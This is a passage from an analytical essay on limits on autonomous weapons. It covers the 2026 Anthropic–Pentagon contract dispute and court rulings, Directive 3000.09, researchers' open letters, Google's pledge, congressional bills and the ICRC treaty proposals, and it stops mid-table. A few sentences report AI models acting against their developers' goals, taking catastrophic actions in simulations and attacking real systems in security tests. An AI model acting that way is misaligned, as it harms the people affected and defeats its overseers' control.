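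Horowitz also expects armies to insist on reliability, because their own soldiers die when weapons malfunction. That incentive is strong when a drone might turn around and hit its own base, but weaker when it might mistake a farmer for a fighter, because the army may never learn of that mistake.

The same problem makes human error hard to measure. To calculate an error rate, an army needs to know how many attacks its soldiers made, how many of the dead were civilians and which of those deaths resulted from mistakes. Investigators usually arrive late, if they can reach the site at all. Exercises provide better records, but soldiers in an exercise are not afraid of dying, and fear is one of the main reasons to expect machines to do better.

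Comparing two low failure rates also takes many trials. Testers would need about 2,300 trials each of the soldiers and the machine, in matching conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 1% at the usual level of statistical significance.

The choice of comparator can determine whether a system passes. A machine might perform better than an exhausted conscript but worse than a rested crew with time to call a lawyer. Existing weapons can be an even easier standard to meet. Horowitz notes that a radar-seeking missile from the 1980s will destroy a radar on the roof of a school, and nobody can stop it after launch. A new weapon could therefore match that missile and still hit the school.

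In many operations, the realistic comparison is between a team with the software and a team without it. Testers would then have to measure how well people catch the software's errors at the speed of real operations. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten with five minutes per target may catch very few with 20 seconds, so a test at the slower pace would overstate how safe the team is.

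## What happened when Anthropic rested a weapons limit on reliability?

Anthropic's contract terms with the US military reflected its doubts about the reliability of its Claude models. The terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". When the Pentagon asked the company to drop both limits, it refused and defended the weapons limit mainly by saying the technology was not ready. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Two courts have since ruled on that decision and reached opposite results.

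### The two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes looser terms than those for commercial customers. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The two limits applied throughout and at first caused no trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

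The limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what military users asked Claude to do. An officer who used Claude to select and attack targets would have broken those terms, but Anthropic might never have found out.

The weapons limit was categorical in form, because it set no failure rate below which the military could go ahead. But the reason for it was largely technical. Anthropic's usage policy covered "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", and Claude may be ready for them later.

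In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. That section of his memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Since no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, using Claude to run a weapon could be lawful if it complied with the general law of war.

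Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

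### What Amodei said in public and in private

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that these weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable. His argument fails the improvement test because it would no longer apply once the systems were reliable enough, and the research he offered was meant to help make them so.

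He defended the surveillance limit by appealing to democratic values instead. Better technology would not remove that objection, because a system that can accurately track the movements and friendships of millions of people threatens their freedom more than one that often confuses them with one another.

In private, Amodei combined the two arguments when he discussed domestic surveillance. He had been exchanging emails and draft contract language since December with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon. He told Michael that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which is an objection about errors. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would apply even to a system that made no errors. In her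 March summary of the dispute, Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic considered Claude "not ready" for either use, according to the text posted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

Anthropic emphasised reliability as the reason for its weapons limit, but it probably had reasons of principle too. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is close to the objection that obedient machines would concentrate power. Anthropic later told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

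### What the reliability argument gained and cost

Anthropic could object on grounds of reliability without appearing to judge military policy. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. An AI company plausibly knows more than a general about how its model fails, but it has no comparable authority on whether a machine may ever decide to kill someone. The argument also suited a company that wanted to keep working with the military. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) expressed support for all lawful national security uses of AI apart from the two exceptions.

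Anthropic's terms set no test, threshold or independent judge for when Claude had become reliable enough, so in practice Anthropic would decide. Joint research might have produced tests that both sides accepted, though these are hard to design for a general language model.

The argument also left room for exceptions. Michael has said that he asked Anthropic about cases such as an incoming missile and a swarm of drones, and that the company offered him exceptions. In a court declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one.

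Exceptions of this kind make sense if the only objection is unreliability. An incoming missile has no civilians on board, and a human may be too slow to stop it, so an imperfect automatic defence could be much better than none. Someone who objects to machines killing people could also accept this defence, because destroying a missile kills nobody. A defence against drone swarms might be harder to classify if it could also fire on the crews who launched them.

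The Pentagon's difficulty was who would grant an exception, and when. A commander with a missile minutes away cannot wait for a supplier's approval, and negotiators could not list every emergency in advance. Michael told Hegseth that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond the usage limits themselves. But a supplier that offers to consider exceptions one at a time has to judge particular operations, which Amodei had said he did not want to do. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by writing missile defence into the contract as a permitted use.

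### From an unreliable model to an untrustworthy supplier

On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented. The formal decision followed on 3 March and was based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had approved the day before, while he was still negotiating with the company.

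Michael argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that their behaviour can drift. If the Pentagon kept using Claude, he wrote, it would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic had said that nobody could count on Claude to choose targets correctly, and Michael now used the same unpredictability as a reason not to trust Anthropic.

The two claims use different senses of "reliable". A model is unreliable if it makes mistakes, such as identifying a bus as a tank, while a supplier is unreliable if it might withdraw its product or secretly change it. Every current language model makes mistakes, including those of Anthropic's competitors, and the government eventually conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that only "trust" remained as a reason to single out Anthropic.

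The technical case against Anthropic also changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic answered that a model on military systems is static, and that the company cannot reach it, change it or switch it off. A week later, in his next declaration, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

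Unpredictability came up again on 19 May, when Anthropic's separate challenge reached the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas said, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

Taken alone, this is an odd argument for the government to make. If Claude is unpredictable, that is a good reason to keep it away from weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to undo the Anthropic terms that did so. A more consistent version is that a buyer can test for a model's ordinary mistakes and plan around them, but may not be able to tell whether a refusal in the middle of an operation is a mistake or a restriction the supplier built in. A buyer worried about hidden restrictions could reasonably prefer a supplier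 that wants none.

A moral argument would probably not have protected Anthropic either. The Pentagon objected to the restriction itself, and a supplier that refuses on grounds of conscience may look even less likely to give way. Amodei used moral language too, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. But by insisting that Claude could not be trusted with certain tasks, the company gave its opponents a description they could use for another purpose.

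### Other grounds for the same limit

Many groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but not all of them shared its reasoning. A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists defended the limit on autonomous weapons on moral grounds. For the moment, they and Anthropic wanted the same contract language. The theologians' reason for it would still apply if the models became reliable, but Anthropic's stated reason would not.

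Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". This matters for any limit based on reliability because outsiders depend on developers to disclose what their models cannot do. If a supplier can lose its military business by insisting that its product is not ready, its competitors have a reason not to disclose their own doubts.

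OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract allows the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI has said that this limit refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen it.

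This wording gives the supplier no say over when the technology is ready. It also adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules, because it requires human control only where those rules do. How much it restricts the military therefore depends largely on the Pentagon's own directive on autonomy. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic was losing.

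| Position | Reason for limiting autonomous weapons | When the limit would stop applying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Claude is not reliable enough yet | When Anthropic agrees that it is |
| The theologians' brief | Moral | Not because of better performance |
| OpenAI's contract | Existing law and policy | Wherever these do not require human control |
| "Any lawful use" | None beyond the law | Wherever the law allows the weapon |

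### Too weak a limit, or too strong?

Supporters of a permanent ban see Anthropic's limit as weak because it is temporary. The company accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be needed and offered to help make them work, so its position was closer to Arkin's moratorium than to the campaign for a treaty. The "expiration date" that Rosert and Sauer warned about in 2019 could come quickly for a limit based on a language model's reliability, since companies release new versions several times a year.

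Anthropic would decide when the limit expired, and it had a great deal of money at stake. It estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. A supplier under that much pressure has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is ready. Anthropic did keep the limit when it faced those losses, which is some evidence that it was sincere. A temporary limit can also prevent deaths while it lasts, and it may be easier for a supplier to maintain than permanent opposition to the weapons.

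Critics on the government's side thought the limit gave Anthropic too much power. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind this accusation is that voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but not the head of a software company. Armed forces also have to plan years ahead, which is difficult if a supplier can decide what its terms mean during an operation.

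An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified it as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Lin noted that the record did not even show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability, the law or morality.

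The usual answer to the veto argument is that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Hegseth had said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The law blog Notice & Comment contrasted the rarely invoked security law the Pentagon used with the ordinary procurement channels it could have used to wind down the relationship. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is not much of a veto when other companies will sell a similar one. It would be closer to a veto if no other model could do the job, or if contractors had built Claude so deeply into their products that the military could not easily remove it. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove it.

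### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Lin suspended the government's measures in San Francisco on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

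In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. In her view, the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term.

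Lin thought the government's conduct undermined its stated fears. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The Pentagon's rules also called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was running the negotiations.

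On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin had been less troubled by one such case, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

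| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

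The different definitions explain part of the disagreement, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges also disagreed about the government's motive, though they were not reviewing exactly the same acts. Lin also ruled on Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised that ban.

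Katsas wrote in the opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, it makes no legal difference whether a supplier restricts its model because the model makes mistakes or because the supplier thinks the use is wrong. Citing reliability may have helped Anthropic in public debate, but it gave the company no protection under this law.

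Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words like "sabotage", must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, so the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

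Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon. Lin listed as undisputed that language models can act against their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. But she presented the claim about weapons as Anthropic's belief. Her ruling would have been the same if that belief were mistaken, because the Constitution protects sincere criticism whether or not it is correct. The appeals court had to decide whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic's restrictions as a risk, and it could answer yes without finding them technically unnecessary.

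Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the two judges in the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, and that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the September ruling and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law both still stood.

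## How else do AI researchers' reliability claims reach policy?

Anthropic put its doubts about reliability into contract terms, which the Pentagon rejected. Similar doubts appear in the Pentagon's own weapons rules, in researchers' letters to governments and in bills before Congress. Companies have also made public pledges, although the best-known one, Google's, followed a protest on moral grounds.

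### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz, whose office had rewritten it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

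Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks the ones it finds. The directive requires the Army to design the drone so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. An officer might meet the requirement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch. The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask an operator for more input.

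The Army then has to test the drone in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The directive defines failure to include errors caused by jamming and decoys, so the Army could not dismiss such an error as the enemy's doing. The Army must also test changes engineers make after the first operational tests.

Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it again before the Army fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The Army needs new approval to use the drone later against substantially different targets or in a substantially different environment.

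Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting at incoming objects. Another covers weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The directive does not apply to mines at all, although the ICRC considers them rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The design and testing rules would still apply, but senior officials would not have to check whether the Army had followed them. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, which the legal database AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

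The directive is mainly a reliability-based limit, since a weapon that passes the tests and the review may go into service. But it gives no figure for how reliable the weapon must be. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and under it the Pentagon need only reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the standard is in practice.

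### The revision that Trump ordered

The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In mid-August, the January 2023 version was still on the official list published by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), *DoW Directives*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since then.

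Trump also ordered an annual review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Officials could use each review to loosen the rules as the technology improves, though they could also tighten them after bad test results. Horowitz saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum and told Breaking Defense that it made sense for policy to adapt as the technology changes.

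A testing rule can also weaken while its wording stays the same. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's first operations, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If the command delivers many new weapons and the testing office shrinks, testers will have less time for each weapon.

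There is also a dispute about what the directive should cover. It regulates weapons, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Reviews would then cover errors that occur long before anyone launches a drone.

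### What researchers have asked governments to do

In 2013 about 270 computing and robotics experts signed a statement calling for a ban on weapons that decide by themselves to use violent force. They argued mainly on technical grounds, saying there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. They also made the moral objection that people must not delegate such decisions to machines.

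The better-known open letter of July 2015, which thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed, made almost the opposite technical claim, predicting that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. Its signatories feared that the weapons would work and be cheap, and that an arms race would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", available to terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

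Like other arms-race objections, the 2015 argument passes the improvement test. The 2013 argument's claim about proportionality has held up better than its claim about target identification. A blanket claim that machines cannot identify targets is out of date, because engineers can now train a munition to recognise a particular kind of tank.

Later position papers focus on relations between states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that military AI could set off arms races and make the world less stable. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, agree and add the technical argument that current safety methods cannot guarantee that advanced models will behave reliably in military use. They cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models sometimes took catastrophic actions and better reasoning did not reduce the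 risk.

| Statement | Technical argument | Strategic argument | Moral argument | What it asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' statement, 2013 | Robots cannot identify targets or judge proportionality well enough | Rival systems may interact unpredictably | Machines must not decide to use violent force | Ban development and deployment |
| Open letter, 2015 | The weapons will soon be feasible | An arms race would spread cheap weapons | Secondary | Ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control |
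| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2024 | Secondary | Arms races and instability | Researchers are responsible for how others use their work | Ban use without human involvement, agree on levels of autonomy and disclose more |
| Fujimoto and Benz, 2026 | Safety methods are inadequate | Escalation between states | Secondary | Negotiate limits with potential adversaries |

Fujimoto and Benz's main request is that other AI researchers develop ways to verify agreements. As an example, they describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a neural network and prove how it will behave. Using technical expertise this way could help a limit last, because it would make the limit easier to enforce without making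 the weapon work better.

None of these statements has led to a treaty, but they show that researchers have not argued from unreliability alone, and that their most famous letter barely used that argument.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven was to use machine learning to label cars, buildings and people in drone footage. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They objected on moral grounds and warned that the contract would damage Google's reputation and make it harder to hire people, but they did not complain that the software mislabelled things.

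A Google executive, Diane Greene, had assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. In the letter, employees replied that once the technology was delivered, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. Google did not cancel the contract, but it chose not to seek a follow-on. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, with no exception for weapons that worked well.

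Google kept the promise but still won defence work over the next three years, detecting corrosion on Navy ships, supporting Air Force maintenance and supplying cloud services to the CIA. Maven also continued, because other companies took over. The head of the Pentagon's innovation unit said in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They did not say that AI had become accurate enough for weapons. In place of the list, the new principles refer to human oversight and to benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, which leaves Google to judge each case.

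Google's promise had lasted less than seven years. It would have passed the improvement test, since making AI more accurate did not resolve the employees' objection, but Google had a different reason to drop it, which was competition. Google only had to edit a web page to do so, whereas a government that leaves the landmine ban has to give the other members its reasons and wait six months.

Google's case shows that categorical wording offers little protection when the organisation that made a promise can withdraw it alone. But it is one company's decision, and it does not show that moral promises are weaker than technical ones. Anthropic's limit, which rested mainly on reliability, survived heavier pressure in 2026, though it was much newer.

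### What Congress has considered

A law would be harder to undo than the current directive, because changing a law takes a vote of Congress. The directive needed only the signature of the deputy secretary of defense. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how the system selected its targets and collect data on failures and near misses.

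These rules would regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, and the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its one categorical rule on AI would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", however reliable the system. The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. Senators may have found the launch ban easy to accept because it takes away little that commanders want.

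Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter. It would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The "or" means a weapon would need only one of these abilities to count, which avoids the loophole that worries campaigners in Geneva.

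Schiff's bill would also limit drones that lose their radio link to attacking only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A Ukrainian drone that continues towards a chosen tank after jamming would comply. The rule is categorical in form because it contains no error rate. However, the wording appears to let an operator select a whole class of targets in advance, such as enemy tanks. If so, a drone could still hunt for tanks by itself after losing contact.

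The bill would also require weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025. Officials could not loosen that requirement by rewriting the principles, whereas they could under a directive that they revise every year.

Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The committee's draft defence act follows a different Democratic bill, by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and lets the Pentagon decide the details. In July the Arms Control Association described the Senate draft's final passage as uncertain. Recent defence acts have become law in the second half of December, so this one's final wording may not be settled before then.

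### How officials use claims about reliability

People who reject moral claims about military AI still take technical ones seriously. Horowitz, who finds the ethical objections unpersuasive, told Schneider that he could hardly imagine a weapon run by a language model passing the Pentagon's own review. Developers' claims also reach legislators directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for members of Congress, quotes Dario Amodei's statement that frontier AI is not reliable enough.

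Reliability claims can also appeal to armed forces worried about their own troops. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth about the coming revision of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing (Gallego 2026). A senator can make that argument while supporting autonomous weapons. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted testing rules that Democrats had largely written, which suggests that both parties can share such concerns, though the Democrats' bill also contained much that the Pentagon wanted.

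A drawback of reliability arguments is that officials can respond by paying engineers to fix the problem. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to prioritise research on making it reliable and controllable, and it calls for a test range for national security uses. Under Directive 3000.09, the official who oversees reliability thresholds also oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons. Such research can protect civilians, and better tests may keep a bad weapon out of service. But when campaigners who want no autonomous weapons at all raise technical objections, they may help to justify a budget for improving those weapons.

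A claim about reliability also loses force when researchers report progress, as has happened with part of the 2013 statement. There is less evidence that progress has loosened any rule yet. Horowitz called the 2023 revision of the directive "not a major policy change". When Trump ordered the next revision, he cited the technology's evolving capabilities, but he also complained of bureaucracy and of competitors moving ahead. He did not cite test results showing that autonomous weapons had become safe.

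Researchers can fairly reply that an honest claim must change with the evidence. Someone who said in 2013 that software could not recognise a tank, and still says so, is misleading the public and will be less believable when warning about its use in a crowded town. New evidence can also strengthen a warning. In 2026, models attacked real systems during security tests, which gave people a reason to trust capable models less.

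Problems arise when a government bases a lasting rule on a claim that was only about current systems. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the system and task they mean, and the results that would change their minds. For example, testers can check the claim "This model cannot yet tell civilians from fighters in a city", and it does not imply that a model that passes should be allowed to kill. Researchers who would still object to such a model should say so from the start, because an objection raised only after it passes will look like an excuse.

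## How do current treaty proposals and nuclear pledges combine the two kinds of limit?

The main proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons usually take a two-tier approach, which prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest. This is a compromise between a total ban, which would cover the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles, and general rules on use, which would leave armies free to build machines that find and attack people. Either tier can contain reliability-based limits, categorical ones or both.

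### The Red Cross proposal

The most influential proposal comes from the ICRC. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulate the others to keep them under human control, according to Stop Killer Robots' summary, *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*.

The ban on unpredictable weapons has a technical basis. It covers weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, so engineers could make a weapon lawful by making it more predictable. An accurate weapon can still be unpredictable. A drone that circles a valley for a week and attacks only tanks might never hit anything else, but the officer who launched it cannot know which tank it will hit or who will be nearby. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes this uncertainty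 as a general feature of autonomous weapons, whose users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Taken literally, that description would put almost every autonomous weapon under the ban, so governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to allow.

The ban on targeting people is categorical in form. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The quoted wording comes almost directly from the landmine treaty, and like that treaty, the clause makes no exception for weapons that select targets accurately. It would also cover a weapon designed to attack vehicles if an army used it to attack people.

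This ban is worded categorically, but the reasons for it mix ethical objections with concerns about risk. The ICRC has objected on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes", and the UN secretary-general has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In its working paper for negotiators, however, the ICRC relied on risk. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not be likely to break the law, for example by killing soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police would use them and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. If the weapons became better at recognizing surrender, the argument about combat would weaken, but the concern about armed groups would remain,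 because those groups would probably find an accurate weapon more attractive.

In a 2019 policy note, the campaign group Article 36 separated these objections into "targeting the wrong people", which is a matter of error, and "targeting people wrongly", which concerns how and why a machine attacks someone even if the law allows the attack. It warned against answering the complaint about errors with "imaginary techno-fixes", meaning unspecified future improvements, and gave Arkin's ethical governor as an example. It also described a workaround that needs no better technology, in which an army orders everyone out of an area and lets its machines attack whoever remains. People still in the area might then have to show that they were not targets, although the law requires the attacker to presume that they are civilians if there is doubt.

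A principled ban on targeting people but not vehicles is awkward, because a drone that destroys a tank usually kills the crew. If the objection is that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, there is little reason to treat the crew differently from soldiers on foot. The ICRC's argument from risk better explains the distinction, since a tank is much less likely than a person to turn out to be civilian.

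For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The strike would be unlawful even if a camera could identify the bus perfectly, because the bus had returned to civilian use without changing its appearance.

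The ICRC's proposal also limits where, for how long and on what scale a weapon may operate. These limits address the total number of mistakes, which an error threshold does not. Suppose one civilian lorry an hour enters a drone's search area, and the drone wrongly attacks 1% of the lorries it sees. On average, it would make 0.02 wrongful strikes in a two-hour mission but more than three in a two-week one, at the same error rate. If the drone may attack only twice before returning, it can make at most two wrongful strikes, however long it flies. All these limits rest on technical grounds, so a government with more dependable machines could reasonably ask for longer missions.

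### What the Geneva text would prohibit

The CCW's expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a draft called the rolling text. The table classifies clauses from an intermediate version dated 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The experts had accepted its wording only provisionally.

| Clause | Ground | Form | Effect of better machines |
|---|---|---|---|
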